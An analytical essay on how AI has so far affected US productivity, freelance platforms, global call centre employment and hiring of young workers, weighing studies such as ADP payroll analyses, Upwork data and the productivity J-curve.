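US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). It grew by 2.1% over the year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the previous three quarters must have averaged an annual rate of about 1.6%. Growth has also averaged about 1.6% a year since 2007, compared with 2.3% from 1947 to 2007, according to ITIF's *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025).

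Economists disagree about whether AI is already visible in such numbers. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford thought so in February, when productivity growth appeared to have doubled in 2025 (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, came round to a similar view in March after statisticians revised the data upwards. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), attributes the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate generative AI. The 2.1% since then is weak evidence of a take-off, although it could include a few tenths of a point from AI.

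If American executives are right about the next three years, AI will add about 0.75 percentage points a year to productivity growth. That would be enough to restore the pre-2007 average, but the effect would be hard to detect because quarterly growth rates can swing by more than that for unrelated reasons.

Building data centres also affects GDP, whether or not anybody gains from using them. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, simulated this effect with the Federal Reserve's main economic model. Spending on data centres and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which doesn't count as American output. The buildout by itself had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the stock market boom that accompanied it. The simulation leaves out any productivity gains from AI. Furman thinks these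 have begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Company managers sound more confident. St. Louis Fed researchers examined 490,000 earnings calls, according to *Fed study* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Managers increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity, according to *AI and Productivity* (St. Louis Fed, 2026), even though the effect isn't clear in aggregate data. Managers have a reason to mention AI on these calls because they are talking to investors.

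### Where the saved time goes

Someone who finishes a report two hours early can start another, polish the first or go home. Only starting another clearly adds to output. Someone who runs a firm's payroll has no second payroll to run, so the firm gains only when it gives that person other work or pays for fewer hours. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 American executives and found that firms' gains come mainly from innovation and higher demand. They think revenue from these arrives late, which would explain why executives perceive larger productivity gains than appear in their firms' results.

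The slowest remaining step in a process can also limit the gains from automating other steps. Suppose a mortgage takes 30 working days to arrange, two for assessing the application and the rest for surveys, legal searches and the customer's decisions. An agent that makes the assessment instant reduces the wait to 28 days. The lender saves some labour but completes few extra mortgages unless the surveyors and lawyers speed up too. Software developers met the same limit when they made many extra commits but far fewer extra releases.

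Other delays come before the agent does any work. An insurer that wants an agent to settle claims has to connect it to policies, medical records and payments, which may be in three systems with different addresses for the same customer. The insurer must also decide how much the agent can pay out without approval, and who answers to the regulator when it wrongly refuses a claim. According to Krass in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Neil Thompson of MIT calls this the "last mile" problem. Cost can also delay automation. Krass describes a study by Thompson and colleagues in which computer vision was worth using only for tasks that account for less than 4% of US labour compensation, because automating a task fully can cost more than it saves.

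National statistics also miss some gains. If a shop used to pay a translator $500 to translate its website and now uses a chatbot subscription, measured spending on translation falls even though the shop gets the same translation. If an accountant gives better advice for the same fee, statisticians may record no change. These gaps in national statistics can't be the main reason for the small effects the executives reported, since they were describing their own firms. But sales per employee can also miss gains, because it may not rise when a firm passes its savings on to customers as lower prices.

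### Reorganisation and the productivity J-curve

Firms may have to do a lot of work before they gain anything from agents. For example, a firm might have 100 employees who produce 100 units a month. It takes ten of them off their normal work to clean up its data and redesign jobs around agents. Measured productivity falls by 10%, because statisticians see 90 units from 100 people and mostly don't count the new way of working as output. When the ten return, the firm produces 120 units. Measured productivity jumps by a third, although it is only 20% above its original level.

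Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson named this dip and rise the productivity J-curve, and the New York Fed (2026) has used it to illustrate the transition to AI. Optimists can use the theory to read weak figures as a sign of gains to come, so it needs separate evidence that firms are making the investment. That evidence is thin so far. Baslandze and colleagues found that adoption at most firms is shallow and consists mainly of buying subscriptions, with little new capital per worker. Some firms may be making investments that wouldn't appear as capital, such as staff time spent redesigning jobs, but many seem not to have begun the investment that the J-curve describes.

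Factory electrification is the usual precedent. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that owners had arranged their factories around large central engines that drove machines through belts. Many first replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the belts, which left the work much as it was. The larger gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

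Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened. The economic historian Paul David reported in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1920. Part of the delay was sensible, because an old factory that still ran was often worth keeping until it wore out.

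### The case for slow diffusion

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to follow a similar path. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between the invention of better models, the development of useful products, and diffusion, in which firms adopt the technology and reorganise to use it well. Models can improve every few months, but people, firms and institutions change much more slowly, so they expect the economic transformation to take decades.

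They think AI spreads most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, and that this slowness is often justified. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals. The tool did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already noticed. Hospitals find such faults by trying a tool on their own patients, and they would still need to do this with a more capable model.

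Narayanan and Kapoor also disputed the claim that AI was spreading at record speed. About 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Firms may take years to reorganise around AI, even though a subscription takes only minutes to buy.

### Could agents spread faster?

The main argument against expecting a long delay is Aschenbrenner's, that a drop-in remote worker would fit into a firm's existing workflows. An agent can also do some of the work of adoption, such as merging customer records or writing the code that connects two systems. Once a firm has connected an agent, it can switch to a better model the next month, whereas a factory owner who wanted a better layout had to rebuild.

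General agents also weaken the argument from cost. A computer vision system often has to be built for one task at one firm, but millions of users can share the cost of developing a general agent. New firms can also avoid reorganisation by organising around agents from the start, as new factories did with electricity. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms already use AI more, and their survey can't cover firms founded after it.

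The reply is weaker on responsibility and unwritten knowledge. An agent can draft a policy on which payments it may approve, but a manager has to accept the risk. Even an agent that has read every document in the company may not know that one customer always disputes the first invoice if nobody wrote that down.

The data from 2026 support the view that AI use is spreading fast. Use in Britain doubled in a year, and people are also spending more time on it. British executives' own use rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week during 2025, and American employees reported 1.8 hours in December, which is 4.5% of a 40-hour week and above the range that Narayanan and Kapoor cited. AI reached that level three years after ChatGPT's release, while electric motors took well over a decade to reach a similar share of factory power. The comparison is rough, since an hour of using a chatbot doesn't replace an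 hour of work, but the early spread of AI looks several times faster.

The evidence on reorganisation supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that within most occupations and tasks, fewer than half of American workers use generative AI. People doing nearly the same job differ in whether they use it, which suggests that most firms haven't redesigned jobs around it. Carollo and colleagues also found that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. These surveys provide little evidence about firms that delegate whole jobs to agents, which is where the two views differ most.

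### Two firms that reversed course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, moved unusually fast. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna bought most of this work from outside contractors, so it could use fewer of them without dismissing its own employees. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting again so that customers could always reach a person.

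Klarna kept the assistant, though, and said in late 2025 that it was doing the work of 853 agents. These are Klarna's own figures, from a period when it was trying to impress investors. If they are roughly right, Klarna automated a large share of its chats almost at once, then took more than a year to find out which customers still needed a person.

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, admitting that it hadn't properly considered whether it still needed the jobs.

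## What has happened to freelancers and call centres?

Klarna could reduce its use of human agents quickly because most of them worked for outside contractors. Commonwealth Bank reversed the job cuts among its own staff. However, Sellers (2026) reports in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't* that the bank also scaled back an arrangement with offshore contractors after an AI rollout, with no formal layoffs of its own employees.

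Freelance work is even easier to cut, because a company can go from ordering ten articles a month to two without dismissing anyone. AI may therefore affect freelancers and contractors before it affects employees. Freelance platforms also record each job and its price, so economists can see changes there that would not show up in a firm's payroll.

### The first signs after ChatGPT

Researchers found that demand on freelance platforms fell soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises several early studies. Demirci and colleagues found that postings for writing and coding jobs that AI could automate fell by 21% compared with more manual jobs, and that postings for image creation fell by 17%. Teutloff and colleagues found that demand fell most for short jobs. Hui and colleagues found that freelancers whose work was exposed to AI lost jobs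 and earnings, even if they had a record of high-quality work.

In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) studied businesses that hire freelancers, using payments data from Ramp, an American expense management company. According to Ramp's *AI's first substitution*, marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr received 0.66% of Ramp customers' spending in late 2021 and 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025. More than half of the businesses that used freelancers in 2022 had stopped. The businesses that had relied on freelancers most spent about three cents more on AI for every dollar they cut from freelance spending.

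The figure of three cents on the dollar probably exaggerates the saving, because it leaves out employees' time. If an employee now writes the product descriptions with a chatbot, the company pays for that time too.

### How much demand has fallen

The best recent evidence comes from *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026), which followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. It measured each line of work's exposure to AI using the chatbot-only scores from *GPTs are GPTs*, rescaled so that translation, the most exposed work, scored 1.

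Their method, difference-in-differences, compares how demand changed after ChatGPT's release in more and less exposed work. Anything that affected all freelancers equally, such as a general fall in hiring, cancels out. The equation is

log(1 + contracts) = β₀ + ρE + λPost + θ(E × Post)

where E is exposure, Post is 1 from the last quarter of 2022 and 0 before it, and θ is the additional change in the most exposed work. Siddiq and Zhang estimated θ at −0.0725, or a fall of about 7.0% relative to work with no exposure. In the last four quarters of the data, the fall was 9.6%.

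Most freelancers are far from that extreme. Average exposure in the sample was about 0.32 on the rescaled measure, which implies a fall of a little over 2%. These percentages apply to one plus the number of contracts, because freelancers had no contracts in many quarters. For a translator who would otherwise have had two contracts a quarter, a 7% fall in that figure means about 10% fewer contracts.

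The sample could bias the estimate in either direction. It includes only people whose profiles were still visible in March 2026, so if translators were more likely than photographers to close their accounts, the true loss is larger than estimated. It also leaves out anyone without a contract in 2022, so some of the missing work may have gone to newcomers.

### Less weight on credentials, more on price

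Siddiq and Zhang also examined what clients look for. They divided each profile into four parts: the freelancer's self-description, education and experience, reputation on Upwork, and hourly rate. For each quarter, they built a model that predicted demand from all four, then used Shapley values to divide each prediction among the parts. A part's Shapley value is the average difference it makes to the prediction when added to every combination of the other parts.

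After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of the first three parts fell by 7.8% in the most exposed work compared with unexposed work, while price's contribution rose by 1.1%. Siddiq and Zhang conclude that clients now care less about credentials and more about price.

The 7.8% is weaker evidence for this than it seems. The four contributions have to add up to predicted demand, so if demand falls by about 7%, their total must fall by about as much. A profile also shows what kind of work someone does, so if clients order fewer translations, a translator's profile will predict fewer contracts, even if the remaining clients value a good degree as much as before.

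A second test is more convincing. Freelancers got more work if their profiles had predicted high demand before ChatGPT, but this advantage narrowed by an extra 6% in the most exposed work, or 10% in the last four quarters. Demand also moved towards cheaper freelancers, although the effect was statistically significant only in those last four quarters, when the gap between expensive and cheap freelancers narrowed by an extra 8%. If clients had started to treat a high price as a sign of quality, demand should have moved towards expensive freelancers instead.

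The shift fits the chatbot studies, in which weaker workers gained most. If any competent translator can produce an acceptable manual with AI, a client has less reason to pay for the best translator.

*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study based on interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, suggests how generative AI could affect earnings. Most of the freelancers used it, and most of those users expected it to shrink their market, though they tended to think it would replace other people. Clients who use the same tools know how quickly the work can be done, and they base the price on the shorter time. For example, a designer who used to charge $100 for five hours' work and now needs two hours might get $40 for the same job, so the hourly rate stays at $20 and the client gets the whole benefit of the extra speed.

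### Fewer simple jobs, larger AI projects

Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026), in *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, compared what people use ChatGPT for with what clients request on Upwork. All six authors work for OpenAI or Upwork. OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money from freelance work, so both companies benefit if readers conclude that AI and freelancers complement each other.

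Some of the findings don't fit that conclusion. Of 63 categories of work, 43 fit a simple pattern of substitution, in which categories that were relatively common on ChatGPT lost share on Upwork and the rest gained share. Content writing's share of postings fell by nearly a third, from 1.84% in the first half of 2025 to 1.27% a year later. Video and animation gained 1.4 percentage points to reach 10%. This work makes up a large part of the Remote Labor Index, on which agents still fail most projects.

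Web development lost two points even though it was rare in the ChatGPT sample. The sample covers only consumer accounts, so it could easily miss developers who use AI through their employers.

A category's share of postings can also rise while its number of postings falls. Chin and colleagues give no totals, but they say content writing postings fell at more than twice the overall rate between early 2023 and early 2025, so postings as a whole fell too.

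Their more optimistic finding concerns AI-related postings, which ask for AI skills, require AI tools or involve improving AI output. Compared with other postings in the same category and month:

- fixed-price budgets were 52% higher;
- freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days;
- posted hourly rates were only 1.5% higher.

AI-related projects are larger than others, but they hardly pay better by the hour. In 2025 Upwork advertised a much bigger premium, with freelancers in AI earning over 40% more per hour than others, according to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025). Some of that premium probably reflected who does AI work, since a machine learning engineer earns more than a data entry clerk with or without AI. The new comparison between AI-related and other projects doesn't show that AI made any project larger, or that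 the writers who lost work are getting the new projects.

The platforms' financial results show a similar move away from small jobs. Fiverr's revenue fell by 10% in the second quarter of 2026, and it lost 700,000 active buyers in a year, leaving 2.7 million, according to CFi.CN's *Fiverr二季营收下滑10% AI冲击加速业务转型* (2026). Fiverr's chief executive said AI was automating simple tasks such as writing and translation, while projects worth over $1,000 were still growing in programming, technology and design. Upwork (2026) told investors its platform was moving towards "higher-value, more complex work and larger clients".

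Some of the buyers Fiverr lost may not have given the work to AI. PYMNTS's *Fiverr Pivots to AI Agents as Traditional Search Erodes* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive also blames an upheaval in internet search. Someone who doesn't see Fiverr in their search results may hire a designer elsewhere.

### Call centres are shrinking worldwide

Global call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026). It has fallen year on year in each of the last eight quarters, and had not done so in any earlier quarter since at least 2009. The decline began in high-income countries. In the United States, customer service vacancies are roughly 10% below their pre-pandemic level, although overall vacancies are above theirs, according to Forrester's *How AI Impacts The Customer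 Service Job Market*.

In middle-income countries, call centre employment used to move in line with other office work. Since ChatGPT's release it has stalled or declined, while other white-collar work has continued to grow. A general slump therefore can't explain the change. AI could, but companies have also been moving customers to apps and websites where they can solve simple problems themselves.

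Revelio Labs found that half of the call centre workers in these countries who changed jobs went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. Only 10.8% went into technical support, customer success, or software and data, where median pay rises by 7% to 13%.

### Why the Philippines is still adding jobs

In the Philippines, contact centres and related business services grew from 1.62 million workers in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025. The industry's own association, which supplied these figures, expects about 1.73 million in 2026 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*).

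Employment can grow in one country while it falls worldwide. Suppose an American company has 1,000 agents in Ohio and 1,000 in Manila, and AI takes over a fifth of their work. If the company cuts 500 jobs in Ohio and adds 100 in Manila, its total number of agents falls by 20%, while the number in Manila grows by 10%. AI may also encourage companies to move jobs abroad. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier.

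Relocation from rich countries only partly explains this, because Revelio Labs found weak call centre employment in middle-income countries as well. The Philippines may be gaining work from other exporting countries. Its industry association also counts jobs outside call centres, so growth in back-office work could offset a fall in telephone jobs.

Growth doesn't rule out displacement either. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan points out that hiring might have been stronger without automation. Employment in the wider Philippine outsourcing industry grew by 8.2% in 2023 but only about 4% in 2025.

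Some job losses may also be missing from the headcount. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* explains that Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without ending their employment. The outsourcing company TTEC has allegedly done this to at least 1,500 people. Former employees say they lost their jobs after the American telecoms company Verizon ended its contract.

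In July 2026 IBPAP, the association for the whole outsourcing industry, lowered its targets for 2028. Revenue per worker in the table is revenue divided by employment, using the lower figure for each.

| Philippine outsourcing industry | Workers | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.9 million | $40 billion | $21,100 |
| 2028, old target | 2.5 million | $59 billion | $23,600 |
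| 2028, new outlook, low | 1.85 million | $43.3 billion | $23,400 |
| 2028, new outlook, high | 2.14 million | $50.5 billion | $23,600 |

At the low end, the industry would earn 8% more than in 2025 with slightly fewer people. Revenue per worker in 2028 is almost the same as under the old target, so IBPAP has mainly lowered its forecast of the industry's size. Quiambao (2026) reports in *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* that IBPAP nevertheless presents the new outlook as a shift from adding workers to increasing the value of each one.

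AI is probably only one reason. Punongbayan calculates that meeting the old target would have required employment to grow by 9.6% a year, which was already unrealistic. Punongbayan also notes that American proposals to discourage offshoring could make clients postpone expansion.

If AI does replace much of this work, countries that export digital services will be hit especially hard. When an American bank spends less on customer service, the bank and its customers keep the saving, while workers in Manila or Cebu lose wages they would have spent locally. The chief executive of TaskUs, an outsourcing company, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25% to 50%. According to an International Labour Organization paper cited by Revelio Labs, few jobs in lower-income countries are among the most exposed to automation, but those that are include a disproportionate share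 of the entry-level office jobs that have given women and young people a route into steady work.

### What this can tell us about salaried work

*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews studies of both markets. Freelance studies generally find lower demand or earnings in work such as writing and translation, while studies of total employment find little effect. Freelancers may be feeling the effects first. They may also be easier to replace than employees, because they often sell finished work that a client can specify in advance and judge on delivery. An employee who writes articles for a company may also know which claims its lawyers will reject and whom to ask about a new product.

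The freelance data are a better guide to which tasks AI can replace than to how many salaried jobs will be lost. They suggest that employees are most at risk where their work resembles a series of small, separate orders. They are of little use for predicting when those jobs will be lost, because an employer has to decide to cut a job or leave it vacant, and can give the employee other work instead.

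Some of the work that freelancers lost may have gone to employees. For example, a marketing manager might now draft articles that the company used to commission from freelancers. Freelance earnings could therefore fall a long way without any fall in salaried employment.

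## Has AI reduced employment so far?

Salaried employment in the United States shows little sign of a general decline caused by AI. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, though analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. But CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links this to high interest rates and inflation. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the largest losses were in leisure and hospitality, where agents can do little of the work.

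One month of data is a poor guide. For October, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reported a gain of 165,000 jobs, with growth in professional and business services, which include many occupations exposed to AI. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, such as a graduate who gives up on finding an office job and returns to university. The rate fell slightly in November because about 178,000 people left the labour force.

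### Why layoff counts are weak evidence

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, while the United States has roughly 160 million payroll jobs.

The count misses jobs that disappear without a layoff announcement or a stated reason, such as when a firm freezes hiring, never advertises a vacancy or doesn't replace people who leave.

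It can also include jobs that AI hasn't taken over. A company with falling sales may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Another may cut staff to pay for its spending on AI. Andy Challenger, whose outplacement firm compiles a widely quoted count of announced layoffs, said in April that the money for those roles was going to AI, whether or not AI was doing the work. A company can also misjudge what its automation can do, as Commonwealth Bank did.

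The number of job cuts attributed to AI varies too much from month to month to reflect changes in what agents can do. In Challenger's count, employers attributed a record 38,579 cuts to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. The count rose to 20,992 in November, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). A few large companies' announcements probably explain most of the variation.

*Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) shows that employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, 160% more than in the same period a year earlier. These made up 21% of all announced cuts, which fell by 41% to 692,510, with government accounting for more than half of that fall. The rise in cuts attributed to AI may mean that AI is displacing more people or that companies have become more willing to cite it, and their stated reasons can't distinguish between the two.

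### The payroll study of young workers

Payroll records avoid this problem because they show whom firms employ, whatever reasons the firms give. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for over 26 million American workers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, a sample of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They divided occupations into fifths by their β exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*.

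| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |
| All ages, most exposed fifth | +4% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is at 89% of its 2022 level, which is 19% below the 110% it would have reached if it had also grown by 10%. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

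Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks similar ADP data through April 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has shrunk by 3.8% a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0% a year in the least exposed. The numbers of young software developers and young customer service workers have both fallen substantially. The lab also finds weaker signs of the pattern among workers up to age 34.

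The 19% is the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs, not the share of these young people whom AI has left without work. Suppose exposed and unexposed jobs each employ 100 young people, and then ten who would have taken exposed jobs take unexposed ones instead. The totals become 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, although just as many young people have jobs. Something like this may have happened in the sample. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss. Still, employment grew in every older age group.

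### From 13% to 19%

The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a fall of 13%. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the November version, reported 16%. Both figures were calculated differently from the latest one, 19%, so the three figures don't show that the fall grew from 13% to 19% in a year.

The 2025 estimates compared workers within the same firm, so they exclude changes that affect a firm's exposed and unexposed jobs equally, such as a bank cutting all hiring by a tenth. The 19% figure compares totals across firms without this adjustment. Measured that way, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026, so it widened by 4 percentage points, rather than the 6 suggested by comparing 19% with the earlier 13%.

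The within-firm estimate has weakened. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their August 2025 sample rules to the current data, the estimated fall in the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank from about 11% to 5% and was no longer statistically significant. In the next fifth, it grew from about 10% to 12%. They had also improved how they matched job titles to occupations, and the within-firm estimates were the most sensitive to such changes. Some of the 19% may therefore reflect which firms young people in exposed jobs work for, as well as whom each firm hires.

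### Fewer hires, but no rise in departures

A firm can reduce its number of junior analysts by dismissing some or by not replacing those who leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured hires and departures of any kind over twelve months, each as a share of headcount a year earlier. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at every age. Among young workers, departures fell at least as much in the jobs most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. Hiring fell more in the most exposed jobs, which explains the employment gap between the two groups.

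A general hiring slowdown hurts newcomers most, because they have no job to keep. It could hurt them more in occupations exposed to AI, because many of these require a degree and so people enter them at 22 or later. A warehouse may have employed its 23-year-olds since they were 18, while an accounting firm has to hire people that age. A slowdown can't be the full explanation, because the same gap appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds.

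The evidence on layoffs isn't unanimous. A study of California unemployment insurance claims, cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among AI-exposed workers with degrees. An increase in one group could be too small to raise overall separations in a national payroll sample.

Pay has changed much less than employment. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) describes a study by Davis, who found that employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged since late 2022 but wages there have not fallen. But average pay can be misleading when hiring slows. If a team has nine people on $90,000 and one junior on $50,000, and the junior leaves and isn't replaced, average pay rises from $86,000 to $90,000 without anybody getting a raise.

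Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also looked separately at pay for people who stayed with their employer and for new hires. Among those who stayed, base pay after inflation grew more slowly in exposed jobs, at all ages. Starting pay for young new hires had no clear relationship with exposure. The pay differences were small compared with the employment gap, but the data leave out bonuses and shares, which are a large part of pay in some of the most exposed jobs. Employers also tend to avoid cutting pay, so wages may respond later than hiring.

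### Does the gap exist nationwide?

The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, and the study includes only firms that stayed in the sample throughout. If young programmers moved from those firms to start-ups, the sample would show the drop in employment at those firms but not the rise at the start-ups.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the gap between the fifths most and least exposed to AI between 2022 and 2024 was 13 percentage points in the ADP sample but only 2 in the survey, with an interval that includes zero.

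| Employers | Gap in ADP sample | Gap in Census survey |
|---|---|---|
| All | −13 points | −2 points |
| Professional, information and financial services | −23 points | −21 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7 points | +25 points |

The two sources give similar results for the industries that do the most digital labour and differ most for schools, hospitals and government. The Census Bureau also changed its population weights in 2024, and the survey's overall gap rises from 2 points to about 5 when respondents are counted without weights. It seems safe to conclude that young people lost ground in exposed private-sector office jobs, but not that the national gap is 19%.

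Studies of total employment find even less effect. Karger and colleagues report that Gimbel and colleagues found the mix of American occupations by exposure to AI broadly stable. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that a follow-up by Gimbel, Kendall and Nunn accounted for underlying differences between exposed and other occupations and again found no link between exposure and total employment. These findings are compatible with the payroll study. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in the Stanford indicators' sample, so even a large change in their employment would barely change the total.

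### Testing the other explanations

ChatGPT appeared during an unusual period in the American labour market, so a gap that opens in late 2022 could have several causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for other differences between occupations. The table gives their estimates of the change in young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed, based on firms in the sample since 2018.

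| Adjusting for | Relative change, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Suitability for remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points (not significant) |

Interest rates began rising in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing makes firms slower to hire. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI. Higher rates should therefore have hurt workers in less exposed occupations more, narrowing the gap between them and exposed young workers. The gap also kept widening after rates had peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that produce goods, so it could miss damage to software or finance. Interest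 rates may well explain much of the weak hiring across the economy, but they poorly explain why exposed young workers fared worse than others.

Technology companies' rapid expansion during the pandemic and later cutbacks seem to explain little of the gap. Leaving those companies out made the gap only slightly smaller, and leaving out computer occupations at every firm hardly changed it.

The timing also counts against overhiring as the explanation. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. Much of this gain probably arose because office staff could work from home while restaurants closed. It had disappeared by November 2022. If this were only a return to normal, the decline should have stopped there, but young people's relative employment in exposed jobs fell another 17 points.

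From 2022, American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of software development in the year they spent the money, which made developers more expensive in the short run. This could explain some lost programming jobs, but not the decline among young customer service workers. The rule also applies to the salaries of developers of all ages, so it doesn't by itself explain why firms held back on juniors in particular. Tests that exclude technology firms and computer occupations are further evidence against the tax explanation.

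**Offshoring and remote work.** If a firm can run a team remotely, it may also be able to hire that team abroad. Beginners may also learn less without colleagues nearby, which would make them less attractive to remote employers. In the payroll data, adjusting for remote work reduced the gap only a little. Jobs also declined in exposed occupations that people mostly can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist.

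Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and found that remote work explained most of the link between AI exposure and fewer junior hires. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with ADP payroll data. When they included both AI exposure and remote work, the link with AI grew stronger and the link with remote work weakened. The profile data rely on an estimate of how senior each role is, while the payroll data use workers' ages, which may explain part of the conflict. Neither study measures offshoring directly, and US payroll data can't show whether a firm that stopped hiring in the US started hiring abroad.

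**Exposure scores also pick up other trends.** Exposed jobs differ from the rest in many ways besides exposure, and education matters most. Adjusting for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap. In the sample of firms followed since 2021, the same adjustment reduces the gap from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap is not statistically significant.

Adjusting for education may remove an effect that has nothing to do with AI. Students who were at school or university during the pandemic may have learned less, so employers might hire fewer of them for jobs that need a degree. But language models may be best at applying the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, in which case the adjustment also removes part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range. Worse schooling can't be the whole explanation, because even in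 occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the most exposed jobs declined and the least exposed grew.

Anthropic classifies conversations with its model Claude as automation or augmentation. Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 10 points more for each standard deviation increase in the share of an occupation's conversations classified as automation, while augmentation made no clear difference. The extra decline linked to automation shrank with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. Interest rates and remote work seem unlikely to explain this pattern. But it doesn't prove that AI caused the losses, because people may be quickest to give AI the routine tasks that firms were already cutting or sending abroad.

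Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite Frank and colleagues, who found that AI-exposed jobs had begun to deteriorate before ChatGPT was released. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their results descriptive patterns that cannot establish how much of the change AI caused.

### Do firms that adopt AI hire fewer juniors?

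If AI reduces junior hiring, the reduction should be largest at firms that use it. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found early-career declines like those in the United States, but Karger and colleagues report that the declines were not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted generative AI. This is probably the best single piece of evidence against AI as the main cause. It suggests that something else, such as weaker demand, could have affected exposed jobs at both adopting and non-adopting firms.

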